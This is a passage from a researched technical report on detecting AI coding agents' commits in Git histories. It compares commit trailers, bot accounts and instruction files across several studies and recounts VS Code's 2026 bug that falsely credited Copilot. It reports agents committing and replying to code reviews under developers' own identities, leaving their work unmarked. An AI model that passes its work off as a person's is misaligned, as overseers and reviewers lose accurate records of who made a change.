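Claude Code's trailer doesn't distinguish the first row from the second, but Aider's does. Neither program's default can distinguish the third row from the fourth. Confusing the first and second rows lowers the precision of a search for markers, and confusing the third and fourth lowers its recall.

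Most real commits fall somewhere between the rows. If the agent wrote 200 lines and Nora rewrote 150 of them before asking it to commit, the trailer would be the same as on a commit she never read, because it has no field for a percentage or a list of lines. A statistic such as "30% of our code came from Claude", if calculated by adding up the lines in commits with a trailer, would count Nora's 150 lines as the agent's and leave out everything she committed herself.

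The trailer also doesn't show whether anyone supervised the agent, and neither does the rest of the commit object. Codex's sample configuration starts with a read-only sandbox and lets the model decide when to ask for approval, so a person may have reviewed and approved the commit command. Another user may have turned approvals off and left the agent unattended.

Because `git commit --amend` keeps the original author, an agent that amended Nora's hand-written commit would add its own changes under her name, possibly with no trailer. According to Anthropic's release notes, Claude Code now blocks this command in auto mode, where it runs many commands without asking first, unless the agent made the commit during the same session.

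A commit message that sounds like an agent's is also not good evidence that an agent wrote the code. Aider writes its messages by giving a second, cheaper model the changes and the chat history, and its `/commit` command will do this even for changes that a person made, in which case the model wrote only the message.

### A repository in which agents made every commit

Recall is normally hard to measure, but one mathematics project offers a way to do it. In *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\*=RE*, Lu, Deng and colleagues (2026) state that language-model agents wrote all of the project's code and commits. If that is right, every unmarked commit in the repository is an agent-written commit that a search for markers would miss.

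The project translated a long proof into Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. The theorem concerns a test in which a referee questions two provers who share quantum entanglement but cannot communicate. It is an important part of the proof of MIP\* = RE, a result about the problems whose answers such provers can prove to a referee. The team built the 126,367-line library between 7 March and 24 June 2026. People set the goals, decided what to do when the formal version disagreed with the published proof, and checked the final statements.

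The agents worked through Claude Code, Codex, OpenCode and TeXRA, a multi-agent system that members of the team had described in earlier work. Some sessions ran in developers' own terminals, while others started automatically on GitHub, for instance to repair a change that had failed a check.

To see how much of this was visible in the history, the team examined all 2,778 commits leading to the 24 June version. They grouped the different names each author had used, then looked for agents in the author field and co-author trailers.

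| What the commit contains | Commits | Share of all commits |
|---|---|---|
| An agent-named account as author | 464 | 16.7% |
| A person's account as author, with an agent in a trailer | 324 | 11.7% |
| A person's account as author, with no agent in a trailer | 1,990 | 71.6% |

Agents wrote all 2,778 commits, so recall is the share that carry a marker. Accounts alone identify 464 commits, or 16.7%. Trailers identify another 324, which brings the total to 788, or 28.4%, so a researcher who used both markers would miss more than 70% of the commits.

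The result looks even worse to someone checking a particular developer's commits. Of the 2,314 agent-written commits that list a person's account as the author, only 324 (14%) name an agent in a trailer. The other 1,990 could be mistaken for the developers' own work.

Lu and colleagues attribute the gap to the project's early phase, when agents ran in local terminals, inherited the identity configured on the host machine and committed without trailers. The team set up separate bot identities and co-author trailers only later. The 28.4% is therefore an average across both phases, and the rate could be far higher in the last weeks than in the first. A reader who saw only the totals might mistake this change in configuration for a gradual shift from mostly human work to agent work.

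Merging may have contributed too. The team merged 1,790 pull requests by 24 June. An ordinary merge adds at least two commits, so that many would have produced at least 3,580. The history has 2,778, which suggests that the team squashed or rebased many of the pull requests. If an agent opened a pull request with a developer's credentials and the team squashed it, the new commit would normally name the developer, even if a bot account had made the original commits. The published totals don't separate this effect from that of the missing configuration.

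The count left out another marker in the history. The automatic repair agents put a tag such as `[claude-review-fix]` in the subject line of their commits, and another program used the tags to stop the repairs after five in a row. The team's figures would count a tagged commit as unmarked if it had a person's name as author and no trailer. A search that included the tags might therefore find more than 788 commits. The 28.4% recall is for accounts and trailers combined.

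The discussion on GitHub could further mislead an investigator who looks beyond the commits. Automated reviewers with bot accounts opened all 6,426 comment threads attached to particular lines of code. Of the 790 replies in those threads, 782 came from accounts that GitHub classes as user accounts. According to Lu and colleagues, agents posted those replies too, using the developers' GitHub credentials, so the exchange would look like developers answering a review bot.

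An outsider would still have had good reason to suspect heavy agent use in this project. The repository holds standing instructions for agents, prompts for automated review and 147 dated reports on audits and sessions. Such files show that a team worked with agents, so an unmarked commit may still be an agent's work, but they don't identify which commits the agents made.

The 28.4% comes from one project, so it is doubtful how far it applies elsewhere. It also relies on the team's own claim that agents wrote every commit, which required the developers to remember, over several months, that nobody had fixed a typing error or resolved a conflict by hand. A few forgotten commits would hardly change the result, though. Even if humans had written 100 of the unmarked commits, recall would rise only to 788/2,678, or 29.4%.

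The mixture of tools limits the comparison more. Claude models accounted for about 7% of the tokens, the units of text that models read and write, in the project's usage records, and GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 for about 80%. Those records omit token counts for the automatic jobs on GitHub, some of which ran Claude Code, and tokens are a poor guide to the number of commits anyway. But the recall figure doesn't measure how often Claude Code's default trailer survives. Recall could be much higher for a team that used only Claude Code with its default settings, and close to zero for one that used only Codex with its trailer off.

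The project could not test precision because its repository had no human commits that a search could mislabel as agent-written. A program that labelled every commit "agent" without looking at it would have scored 100% on both measures.

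## Codex and Claude Code in a census of repositories

Lu and colleagues knew how many commits their agents had made, but nobody knows that number for public software as a whole. A large search can still show how much the count depends on the marker a researcher looks for. In June 2026, Khosravani and Mockus published a census based on such a search. They used snapshots from December 2024, October 2025 and April 2026 of World of Code, a research collection that indexes more than 180 million Git repositories from GitHub, GitLab, Bitbucket and other sites.

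The census of repositories and a dataset of agents' pull requests gave nearly opposite results for two popular agents. Claude Code had hundreds of thousands of commits in the census but appeared in few of the pull requests. Codex accounted for most of the pull requests but was almost absent from the commits.

### Four kinds of trace

Khosravani and Mockus sort agents by the main trace they leave. Each trace needs its own search:

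| Trace | How they searched for it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Bot account | Look up the agent's email address in an index of commit authors | OpenHands, 20,863 commits |
| Message signature | Look for a fixed phrase or trailer in commit messages, ignoring case | Replit, 312,705 commits |
| Author-name suffix | Scan authors' names for an added tag | Aider, 195,029 commits |
| Configuration file only | Look for the agent's own files, such as `copilot-instructions.md` | GitHub Copilot, 92,276 projects |

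The commit counts are for October 2025, and the Copilot count is for December 2024. OpenHands is an open-source agent. Replit is an online programming service whose agent commits its work automatically with a standard message.

World of Code normally merges the different spellings of a developer's name into one identity, which would have turned `Nora Lind (aider)` back into Nora Lind. Khosravani and Mockus therefore searched the unmerged names for the `(aider)` suffix. In the December 2024 snapshot, they found it on commits by 355 developers, while only four projects contained an Aider configuration file.

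The last row covers agents that leave a trace in fewer than 0.5% of commits, so their files are almost the only evidence of their use. A product can move out of this group. Copilot was in it in December 2024, but by October 2025 its cloud agent had made 1,127,201 commits under its own account.

To check that the lookups worked, Khosravani and Mockus also searched for Dependabot, an older bot that updates dependencies, and found 471,794 commits in the December 2024 snapshot. Searches of that snapshot for Claude Code and Codex, which both came out in 2025, found nothing.

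### Checking the matches by hand

For each combination of agent, trace and snapshot, Khosravani and Mockus drew a random sample of matches and labelled each one as correct, wrong or uncertain. They report 495 labels, but the sample sizes they list add up to 485. They had no data left to check from the December 2024 snapshot.

| Trace | Precision, October 2025 | Precision, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
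| Bot account | 100% of 92 (96.0–100) | 100% of 92 (96.0–100) |
| Message signature | 75.0% of 80 (64.5–83.2) | 90.5% of 95 (83.0–94.9) |
| Author-name suffix | 78.9% of 38 (63.7–88.9) | 86.8% of 38 (72.7–94.2) |
| Configuration file | Not checked | 92.0% of 50 (81.2–96.8) |

The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals, which allow for the small samples.

The suffix is probably more reliable than these figures suggest, since a tag like "(aider)" is hard to mistake for anything else. In each snapshot, eight of the 38 labels were for a different search, for authors with the display name Claude. Claude is also a common first name, so that search mostly found people. None of its eight matches was correct in October 2025, and four were in April 2026. Without them, 30 out of 30 matches were correct in October 2025 and 29 out of 30 in April 2026.

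Checking by hand exposed a worse error in the search pattern for Replit, which looked for "Generated by Replit" and matched only four commits in the October 2025 snapshot, one of them correctly. It had missed a trailer, `Replit-Commit-Author:`, that Replit normally adds. The corrected pattern matched 312,705 commits. One wrong phrase can therefore cause a search to miss nearly all of an agent's marked commits, which would make the agent look almost unused.

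The 75% precision for message signatures shouldn't be applied directly to Claude Code. The table pools several agents, and their sample sizes didn't follow their commit counts, since the target was 30 labels for some agents and 8 for the others. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) offers a more direct check. It searched author and co-author fields for "claude", "cursor" and "copilot" and found 48,563 commits in 1,219 repositories. All 500 commits that the researchers inspected were correct, which is compatible with an error rate of up to about 0.6%. Most of those repositories probably had far more commits by the Claude agent than by people named Claude.

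Both checks establish that a marker refers to the agent, which is easier than establishing that the agent wrote the code. Khosravani and Mockus also tried to establish who wrote the code by dividing the 146 correct message matches into "primary" commits, which an agent had authored or formatted automatically, and "trailer" commits, which a human had authored and an agent had co-signed. Only seven, or 4.8%, were trailer commits.

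That figure is weak evidence about Claude Code, because its trailer doesn't show who wrote the code and the labellers had little evidence besides the commit message. The sample also included Replit and other agents that mark commits differently. Khosravani and Mockus say they did not measure what share of all Claude Code matches were trailer commits, and they recommend reading the matches as "agent-touched".

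### Two counts of Claude Code's commits

In the October 2025 snapshot, all methods together found 850,157 Claude Code commits. A search for `noreply@anthropic.com` in the author field alone found 28,154, or 3.3% of them. The April 2026 snapshot, which covers a separate period from December 2025, had 886,122 Claude Code commits, of which 4.0% were identifiable from the author field.

The gap exists because Claude Code marks commits in a trailer by default, so an author search finds only the exceptions, such as commits by people who use Tietze's settings. With the other markers included, Claude Code came second only to Copilot's cloud agent in October 2025. Counting only bot accounts would have made it look like a minor agent.

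Searching only commit messages would also have missed some commits. Of the 28,154 commits with Anthropic's address as author, 21,971 also had a message signature. The other 6,183 could be identified only by the author field, which is also the result of Tietze's settings when the trailer is off.

The 3.3% is recall against the commits that the other methods found. Recall against all of Claude Code's commits must be lower, because no method in the census can find a commit whose developer turned the trailer off or ran `git commit` by hand. Khosravani and Mockus call their total a lower bound for this reason.

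The total is probably low even for marked commits. Robbes and colleagues searched GitHub on 20 October 2025 and got about 2.7 million matches for `noreply@anthropic.com` in author and co-author fields, roughly three times the census total. GitHub's match counts are approximate, but *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) reports an even larger number, 7,786,771 commits with a Claude trailer, collected from GitHub over the agent's first 13 months. The two census totals cover about the same time and add up to 1.74 million, less than a quarter of that number.

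Part of the difference may come from forks, copies of a repository under another account, which Khosravani and Mockus removed before counting. World of Code is also slow to collect new commits, so each snapshot is missing many from its last months. Neither reason has much to do with how developers use Claude Code, so the census is better suited to comparing markers than to measuring how much code the agent writes.

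False matches inflate the total, so it is not a strict lower bound. If a quarter of the 850,157 matches were wrong, about 640,000 would remain. The check of 500 commits suggests that the real error rate is much smaller, and the missing commits almost certainly outnumber the false ones.

Khosravani and Mockus also looked at the 315,426 projects that had at least one marked agent commit in the April 2026 snapshot. In those projects, marked commits rose from 1.6% of commits not made by ordinary bots in December 2025 to 6.7% in March 2026. The other 93.3% combines human commits with any unmarked agent commits, including nearly all of those made with Codex.

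### The opposite result from pull requests

Li, Zhang and Hassan (2026), in *AIDev*, describe a dataset of 932,791 pull requests by five agents. The pull requests come from 116,211 GitHub repositories and go up to 1 August 2025. Khosravani and Mockus set them beside their own October 2025 counts:

| Agent | Pull requests in AIDev | Commits in the census |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | 814,522 | 843 |
| GitHub Copilot | 50,447 | 1,127,201 |
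| Cursor | 32,941 | 0 |
| Devin | 29,744 | 215,998 |
| Claude Code | 5,137 | 850,157 |

The two columns count different things over different periods, but every pull request contains at least one commit and can contain many, so Codex must have made far more than 843 commits.

The datasets were also built by searching in different places. An earlier paper by Li, Zhang and Hassan, *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (2025), lists the searches. It identified Codex and Cursor by branch names starting with `codex/` or `cursor/`, Copilot by the branch and account together, Devin by the account that opened the pull request, and Claude Code by "Co-Authored-By: Claude" in the text of the pull request.

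That last search would miss a pull request whose commits carry the trailer but whose description doesn't. It also covers only an early period in the agent's history. According to Robbes and colleagues, opening pull requests became part of Claude Code's workflow only on 29 September 2025, almost two months after AIDev's last entry. Until then, developers could still open one themselves from a branch of Claude Code commits. The 5,137 figure is therefore a poor measure of how much of Claude Code's work went through pull requests, then or later.

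Khosravani and Mockus describe the two datasets as capturing "nearly disjoint" groups of agents. This is accurate for Codex, since their commit search found only 37 of the 84,704 repositories with Codex pull requests in AIDev. The datasets overlap much more for Claude Code. Over AIDev's period, the commit search found 7,102 repositories that used Claude Code, of which 79% were missing from AIDev. The other 1,500 or so make up more than three-quarters of the 1,915 Claude Code repositories in AIDev.

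The choice of dataset can also change what agents appear to do. Khosravani and Mockus sorted Devin's pull requests and commits by the type of change given in their titles. New features made up 45% of the pull requests but 21% of the commits, while fixes made up 27% of the pull requests and 46% of the commits. They attribute this to how people deploy the agent. A simpler explanation is that a pull request titled as a new feature often contains one commit that adds the feature and several that fix it. The two samples also came from different repositories and periods, so the comparison doesn't show which explanation is right.

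### Why Codex is missing from the commits

Khosravani and Mockus attribute Codex's absence to squash merges. They say that Codex and Cursor work in the cloud and deliver pull requests, and that squashing these removes the agent's name. They argue that Claude Code and Devin keep their markers because these agents commit directly.

After a squash merge, GitHub keeps the original commits attached to the pull request, so the explanation can be tested. If squashing had removed Codex's markers, the original commits should still have them.

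In September 2026, Takerngsaksiri and colleagues examined those commits for merged pull requests in AIDev's more popular repositories. They report that Codex's commits are under the developer's GitHub login and that fewer than 2% carry any marker. Because so few commits had a marker to lose, squashing explains at most a small part of the gap.

Squashing may explain more of Cursor's absence from the commit count. In the same study, an average of 72.9% of the commits in a merged Cursor pull request had a marker. Squashing could have removed these markers if a person's account had opened the pull request. Copilot also works through pull requests, but its own account opens them, so its name survives squashing. This may be why Copilot leads the count and Cursor is absent from it, although the census probably also missed Cursor's account.

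Other evidence also suggests that Codex commits lack the marker. Robbes and colleagues found about 2.1 million GitHub matches for the `codex/` branch prefix but only 305 commits with the address `codex@openai.com`. OpenAI's sample settings for the command-line version also show the co-author trailer turned off, though those settings may not apply to Codex's cloud tasks.

Incomplete search patterns also lowered the count, as with Replit. Khosravani and Mockus first searched commit messages for the word "codex", which also matched projects and data fields of that name. They then narrowed the pattern to "Generated by Codex" or "codex-cli". This would miss the trailer `Codex <noreply@openai.com>` and the phrase "Generated with Codex", which Takerngsaksiri and colleagues include in their rules.

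Even a better search pattern would miss most Codex commits. Suppose that each of the 814,522 pull requests contained one commit, the median for merged Codex pull requests in the September study, and that 2% of those commits had a marker. A perfect search for markers would find about 16,000 commits, nearly 20 times the census count, but would miss the other 98%. The rules behind the 2% figure also miss some markers, including the `noreply@openai.com` trailer, so the true share might be a little higher. The finding that the commits use the developer's login doesn't depend on those rules.

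This makes Codex an exception among cloud agents. The best evidence of its work is usually the branch name, which is recorded in the pull request and not in any commit.

Suppose that Codex fixes a rounding error for Nora on a branch called `codex/fix-rounding`, in one commit under her name. If Tom uses an ordinary merge, GitHub's default message for the merge commit names the branch, and this search would find it:

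```
git log --merges --grep='codex/'
```

If a developer squashes or rebases a Codex pull request instead of creating a merge commit, a plain copy of the repository may contain no sign of Codex. The evidence lost is the branch name, not an author or trailer. On GitHub, the pull request itself would still show the branch. Robbes and colleagues note that Codex's pull requests can also link to a detailed record of the agent's session, but the record is on OpenAI's servers and is not public.

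### Who made the commits in an agent's pull request

Finding an agent's pull request still leaves the question of who made each commit in it. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues classified commits with two kinds of rule, and a match on either one was enough:

| Agent | Author's login | Text in the commit message |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot | `Copilot` | `Co-Authored-By: Copilot` |
| Devin | `devin-ai-integration[bot]` | `Co-Authored-By: Devin`, or a link to the Devin session |
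| Cursor | `cursoragent` | `Co-Authored-By: Cursor` |
| Claude Code | `claude[bot]`, `claude-code` | `Co-Authored-By: Claude`, or a "Generated with" line naming Claude Code or followed by a robot emoji |
| Codex | `codex`, `codex-cli` | `Generated with Codex`, `Co-Authored-By: openai-codex` |

They put Dependabot and similar bots in a separate class called automation. Every remaining commit counted as human.

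They applied the rules to merged pull requests from December 2024 to July 2025 in repositories with at least 500 stars. A star is GitHub's equivalent of a bookmark.

| Who made the pull request, according to AIDev | Pull requests | Average share of commits classed as agent | Pull requests with only agent commits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devin | 1,813 | 80.1% | 56.9% |
| Copilot | 1,428 | 81.6% | 51.8% |
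| Cursor | 569 | 72.9% | 54.1% |
| Claude Code | 130 | 57.1% | 40.0% |
| Codex | 2,834 | Not measured | Not measured |
| A person | 4,900 | 0.9% | 0.6% |

The averages give every pull request equal weight. Suppose the agent made the only commit in one pull request and two of the ten commits in another. Its shares are 100% and 20%, which average 60%, but it made only three of the 11 commits, or 27%. So an 80% average doesn't mean Devin made 80% of all the commits.

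Takerngsaksiri and colleagues rightly left Codex out because the rules would have classed nearly all its commits as human. The rules also class some of the other agents' commits as human, but a smaller share.

The Claude Code row is especially hard to interpret for this reason. AIDev includes those pull requests because their text mentioned "Co-Authored-By: Claude", yet on average more than 40% of their commits had no marker. Either developers did a lot of the work themselves or Claude Code made many commits without leaving a marker. The row covers only 130 pull requests, so a few projects that had turned the trailer off could have noticeably changed the average.

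Takerngsaksiri and colleagues treat their shares as minimums because they count unmarked agent commits as human. This reasoning holds for commits an agent made, but not for code it wrote, because agents also mark commits of hand-written code. The researchers acknowledge that their figures show who committed or marked a change, not who wrote it.

The last row is an imperfect test of false positives, because AIDev would attribute a pull request to a person if an agent had made it without leaving a recognizable sign. The 0.9% shows that markers are rare in pull requests attributed to people, but it doesn't rule out unmarked agent work there.

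### What CLAUDE.md and AGENTS.md can show

Some repositories contain files written for agents even though none of their commits has a marker. `CLAUDE.md` and `AGENTS.md` hold plain-language instructions that an agent reads before it starts, such as how to run the tests or which coding style to follow. Other files hold settings, including the commands that an agent may run without asking.

These files are good evidence that somebody prepared the project for an agent. Khosravani and Mockus checked 50 matches by hand, and 46 were configuration files for the agent in question. But Robbes and colleagues dropped Aider's `CONVENTIONS.md` from their searches because most files with that name contained rules for human developers.

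Configuration files are weaker evidence that anyone used the agent. In the April 2026 snapshot, 21,078 projects had a Claude configuration file, and 13,407 of them (63.6%) also had at least one commit with a Claude marker. In the other 7,671, developers may have set up Claude Code without using it, or used it without leaving a marker. A project needed only one marked commit to count among the 13,407, so the 63.6% doesn't measure how much of any project's code came from the agent.

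`AGENTS.md` is also weaker evidence of which agent a team used than it once was. It began as Codex's default instruction file, but other agents have since adopted it, and the Zed editor's agent looks for other agents' instruction files. Khosravani and Mockus list 134,810 occurrences of `AGENTS.md` under Codex, though some of those projects may never have used Codex. Robbes and colleagues class the file as generic, which is safer.

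A repository without agent files may still contain agent work. Robbes and colleagues estimate that 20% of projects with agent files keep all of them out of the repository by listing them in `.gitignore`, the file that tells Git what to leave out. That file is usually in the repository, so an entry for `CLAUDE.md` in it is also a sign that somebody used or planned to use Claude Code.

The date CLAUDE.md was added to a repository is only weak evidence of who wrote a particular commit. The command `git log --diff-filter=A -- CLAUDE.md` finds the commit that added the file. If that was on 4 May, an unmarked commit from June under Nora's name could be the work of Claude Code, another agent or Nora herself. An unmarked commit from April could also be an agent's, because agents don't need an instruction file to work. Either a person or an agent could have written the commit that added the file,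 since both write these files.

The contents of an instruction file can be more useful than the date. Git can show the instructions as they stood at any commit, for example with `git show 7d40b1e:CLAUDE.md`. Robbes and colleagues found instruction files with a rule that agents must never sign commits. If Nora's project had such a rule at the time of a commit, the missing trailer would not be evidence that she wrote the code herself.

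## Visual Studio Code in spring 2026: Copilot credited for work it did not do

In April 2026, an update to Visual Studio Code (VS Code) added Copilot's name to commits that Copilot had no part in. VS Code is a code editor from Microsoft, which also owns GitHub and sells Copilot. Most of the errors so far are the opposite kind, in which an agent made the commit but the history has no marker to show it.

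### Off, on and off again

The trailer comes from a setting called `git.addAICoAuthor`. When the setting is on, the editor is supposed to add this line to any commit that contains AI-generated code:

```
Co-authored-by: Copilot <copilot@github.com>
```

Visual Studio Code's *February 2026 (version 1.110)* (2026) introduced the setting on 4 March with three values. The default, `off`, adds nothing. The `chatAndAgent` value adds the trailer for code from Copilot's chat or agent mode, and `all` also covers inline completions, the suggestions an editor shows while a developer types.

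On 16 April, Dmitriy Vasyura of the VS Code team merged a change that a Microsoft product manager had proposed. According to It's FOSS's *Typical Microsoft! Turns Out VS Code Was Adding Copilot*, the change only switched the default from `off` to `all`. The new default reached ordinary users in the next release.

| Version | Release date | Default | What the release notes say about it |
|---|---|---|---|
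| 1.110 | 4 March 2026 | `off` | Introduce the setting |
| 1.117 | 22 April 2026 | `all` | Nothing |
| 1.118 | 29 April 2026 | `chatAndAgent` | Announce Copilot as co-author by default |
| 1.119 | 6 May 2026 | `off` | Nothing |

Press accounts give other dates. TechRadar's *'That is unacceptable in a professional development workflow'* places the change in March, when the setting existed but was still off. Windows Central's *This could cost people their jobs* gives 16 April, the day of the merge. In a thread on the technology forum Hacker News, *VS Code v1.117.0 automatically adds GitHub Copilot as your co author*, users reported the trailer in version 1.117.0, which Microsoft released on 22 April. Users of the nightly test version could have had the new default a few days earlier.

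The accounts also differ on how broad the default was. heise's *WTF* reports two values, which belong to different releases: `all`, from the proposed change, and `chatAndAgent`, which its staff found when they tried version 1.118 on a Mac.

Visual Studio Code's release notes for 1.118 (2026) announce the default for "chat and agent workflows", but the notes for 1.117 (2026) and 1.119 (2026) don't mention the setting. An investigator who relied on these notes alone would wrongly conclude that the default began a week later than it did, never covered completions and never ended.

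### Why Copilot got the credit

VS Code was supposed to detect whether AI had contributed to a commit, but the detection was faulty. According to It's FOSS, the editor added the trailer to commits that developers had written without Copilot, even for users who had disabled AI features. If Nora turns those features off with the `chat.disableAIFeatures` setting, corrects a rounding error by hand and commits from inside VS Code 1.117, the commit could still list Copilot as her co-author.

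A developer would have had no warning, because VS Code added Copilot's co-author trailer after she confirmed the commit message, and the commit window showed only her own text. It's FOSS describes a developer who replaced a Copilot-generated message with a handwritten one and still found the trailer in the log.

Nora could have caught the line by running `git log -1`, which prints the latest commit as Git stored it. If she hadn't pushed the commit yet, she could have amended it without affecting anyone else. Amending it from the command line would have been safer, since Visual Studio Code applies the setting only to commits made in the editor.

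Even if VS Code had identified every completion correctly, `all` would have made the trailer a poor sign that an agent wrote the code. A commit would get the same trailer whether Copilot's agent mode wrote a whole feature or Copilot only finished half a line, which is AI assistance but doesn't involve a coding agent.

### Objections and an apology

Developers objected mainly to the false credit. A commenter in the Hacker News thread said that naming Copilot on a commit where nobody had knowingly used it was misattribution. In a FreeBSD forum thread, *VS Code inserting 'Co-Authored-by Copilot' into commits regardless of usage (github.com/microsoft)*, a user asked whether a second "author" could affect the right to license the code. The unofficial Apache draft described earlier suggests it would not, because the draft treats an AI system's co-author line as a record of where code came from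 and not as a legal claim.

A more immediate worry is that developers could get in trouble at work. The Decoder's *Microsoft caught sneaking "Co-Authored-by Copilot" into VS Code commits* mentions companies with strict AI policies. A developer at such a company could have followed the policy by turning off every AI feature and still have a commit history that appears to prove a violation. The Decoder also reports that users suspected Microsoft of wanting to inflate Copilot's usage figures, but gives no evidence for this.

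Vasyura apologized on Hacker News for approving the default without enough scrutiny. He denied any ill intent and said the aim was "to support functionality that some customers expect", adding that many similar tools do the same. Claude Code does, but it adds its trailer to commits it makes itself, whereas VS Code had to detect whether AI had contributed to a commit a person was making.

In a GitHub comment quoted in the FreeBSD thread, Vasyura said the feature should never run when AI features are disabled, should not credit AI with changes it didn't make, and needed more tests before the default changed. Some critics told TechRadar's reporter, or wrote in the discussions it covers, that Microsoft shouldn't call this a bug because the change was intentional. They are right about the default change, which somebody proposed, reviewed and merged, but crediting AI with work it hadn't done does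 look like a mistake.

It's FOSS reports that version 1.119 restored the `off` default and fixed the detection. The narrower default in 1.118 should have kept completions from triggering the trailer, but because the detection fix came only in 1.119, it is safer to treat both 1.117 and 1.118 as affected. Given Vasyura's remark about tests, Microsoft might turn the feature on again.

### A false line in a published history

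A new version of the editor couldn't repair existing commits, as one user in the FreeBSD thread pointed out. 3GPP, which writes technical standards for mobile networks, had such a commit in the code for IVAS, a codec that compresses speech and audio. It has a work item, *Revert commit message due to a bug in VS code*, to remove the Copilot line from commit `bbbd2962` and restore the proper message.

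Removing one line from a message sounds trivial, but the message is part of what Git hashes, so the corrected commit gets a new ID, and so does every commit that descends from it. With invented, shortened IDs for the other commits, the change looks like this:

```
Before:  a10c <- bbbd <- 77e2 <- c94f
After:   a10c <- 5d18 <- 0be6 <- 31fa
```

The project's files are identical in both rows. Only the commit before the false line keeps its ID. If 300 commits had followed `bbbd2962`, correcting its message would change 301 IDs. This command counts the descendants on the main branch:

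```
git rev-list --count --ancestry-path bbbd2962..main
```

When the commit IDs change, a maintainer has to replace the published branch, and colleagues have to move their unfinished work onto the new one. Links in bug reports to the old commits no longer match commits on the main branch. The recreated commits also lose their signatures, as they do in a rebase.

The `git revert` command wouldn't correct the trailer, despite the title of 3GPP's work item, because it adds a new commit that undoes the file changes and leaves the old message in place. A project can instead attach a correction as a Git note, which keeps all commit IDs unchanged, but an ordinary clone doesn't download notes. Many projects will probably decide that one wrong line isn't worth the disruption of rewriting history, so investigators will keep finding these trailers for years.

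### How much to trust a Copilot trailer from those weeks

A Copilot trailer that VS Code 1.117 or 1.118 added is weak evidence that Copilot contributed, and still weaker evidence that an agent wrote the code. These trailers are hard to identify because a commit doesn't normally record the editor or its version. Even 3GPP, which has access to its own developers, refers only to "one of the intermediate VS Code releases".

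The date narrows the search at one end. This command lists commits with the editor's trailer from the day Microsoft merged the new default:

```
git log -i --since=2026-04-16 \
  --grep='^co-authored-by:.*copilot@github\.com'
```

No end date is equally safe, because Microsoft rolls out releases gradually and some developers put off updates. A false trailer could therefore date from June or later. An older commit could also carry one, because a developer could have turned the feature on in March and run into the same faulty detection.

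The repository may also contain the setting, since VS Code users can put it in `.vscode/settings.json`, which teams often share through Git. If the file said `"git.addAICoAuthor": "off"` at the time of the commit, the trailer probably came from somewhere else, such as a person or another tool. Developers who had turned on Chronicle, an experimental VS Code feature, may also have a local database of their Copilot sessions, with times and the files the agent touched. It could confirm that Copilot worked on a file that day, though an outsider would have to ask for it.

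The bad default also inflates counts of Copilot-assisted commits. In a hypothetical example, a team makes 100 commits from VS Code 1.117. The editor correctly credits Copilot on the 30 it helped with and wrongly credits it on 20 others. A search for the trailer then finds 50 commits with a precision of 60%. Neither Microsoft's apology nor the press reports give a real error rate.

A researcher who sees Copilot trailers rise in late April and fall in May can't treat the whole increase as false. Before April, most VS Code users had the setting off, so their real work with Copilot carried no trailer. The new default began adding trailers to that work in the same weeks that it added false ones.

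Copilot's cloud agent is largely unaffected because its commits list the bot as author. A search that matches either the bot account or a Copilot trailer should report the two separately.

### Patches for security flaws, and people named Devin

False markers also appear when the editor is not at fault. Anyone can type an agent's name into a trailer, whether to disclose real help, make a joke or shift the blame for a mistake. Some tools also share names with people, so a human co-author can be mistaken for an agent.

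Segal, Segal and colleagues (2026) met this problem in *Agents on the Patch Path*, when they looked for agents' involvement in security fixes. On 23 September 2026, they collected all 35,774 security advisories that GitHub had reviewed, which are public notices that describe a vulnerability and often link to the commit that fixed it. They could search the histories of 7,643 repositories, which accounted for 30,908 of the advisories.

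A broad search for tool names and agent files produced a list of candidate commits. Four stricter rules then decided which to keep:

| Rule | What it accepts | What a match shows |
|---|---|---|
| Message | A co-author trailer with a known tool's name or address, a phrase such as "AI-generated", or a phrase typical of Copilot | Someone or something declared that an agent took part |
| Bot account | An author or committer name identical to one of seven listed bots | The same |
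| Instruction file | A commit that adds a file such as `AGENTS.md` or `CLAUDE.md`, or gives an existing file that name | The commit introduced instructions for agents |
| Configuration | A commit that adds agent settings, such as a file in `.claude` or `.cursor` | The commit prepared the project for an agent |

The paper reports 240,205 commits both before and after this filtering. Either the stricter rules removed nothing, which would be surprising for a search designed to be broad, or one of the figures is wrong. The number of false matches the rules caught is therefore unknown.

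Segal and colleagues then kept only commits whose full ID an advisory cited. They also required the repository to match, because a fork contains the same commits as the original project. This left 440 commits, linked to 498 advisories.

Two of the researchers checked the matches by hand and rejected 29 advisories, or 5.8%. In every case, the commits credited a human co-author whose first name was Devin, which the message rule had matched to the agent Devin.

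There were only two such people. One affected a single advisory. The other contributed to one repository and appeared in 32 advisories. The researchers kept four of these because the commits also contained an explicit "AI-assisted" statement, and rejected the other 28. Without those 28, the error rate would have been 1 in 470, or 0.2%.

The search was almost useless for the agent Devin, however. The rule had apparently matched about 36 advisories, but only three still counted as Devin's work after the check. More than nine in ten matches were therefore wrong, even though the overall figure looks respectable. Khosravani and Mockus had similar trouble with authors named Claude. An investigator should read the whole trailer, including the email address, before treating a first name as evidence of an agent.

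### What the hand check could not catch

The remaining 469 advisories come from 189 repositories. In 448 of them, a cited commit names an agent or is marked as AI-assisted. The other 21 qualify only because the cited commit added an instruction or configuration file, which doesn't show that an agent wrote the fix.

The message rule supports 447 of the 448, and the bot-account rule supports only four, with some overlap. Nearly all the evidence is therefore text that anyone could have typed. Segal and colleagues acknowledge this and call their results declarations, not verified authorship. Their check established that a commit's text fitted the rule, but they had no independent record of whether the agent had done anything.

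A false Copilot line from VS Code would pass such a check because it is identical to a correct one. The study covers the affected weeks and attributes 57 advisories to Copilot. Even if all 57 attributions were wrong, 391 of the 448 advisories would remain, most of them with a Claude marker. The VS Code fault may therefore have inflated the Copilot figure, but it does not undermine the overall finding.

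The 5.8% is an estimate of one kind of false match, and the study doesn't estimate recall. Its rules favour precision and leave out some markers that other studies use. For example, the list of bots doesn't include the accounts of Cursor or Google Jules, and no rule matches the "(aider)" that Aider adds to an author's name. The study also misses agent-made fixes that have no marker.

Among all reviewed advisories, the share with agent evidence rose from 1.0% in 2025 to 4.1% in the first nine months of 2026, with monthly shares of 6.4 to 9.9% from July to September. Part of that rise could come from tools marking more of their commits. Some advisories also link to a test or release commit instead of the fix itself, so a correct marker there may not show who wrote the fix.

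## Recognizing agent commits after the markers are removed

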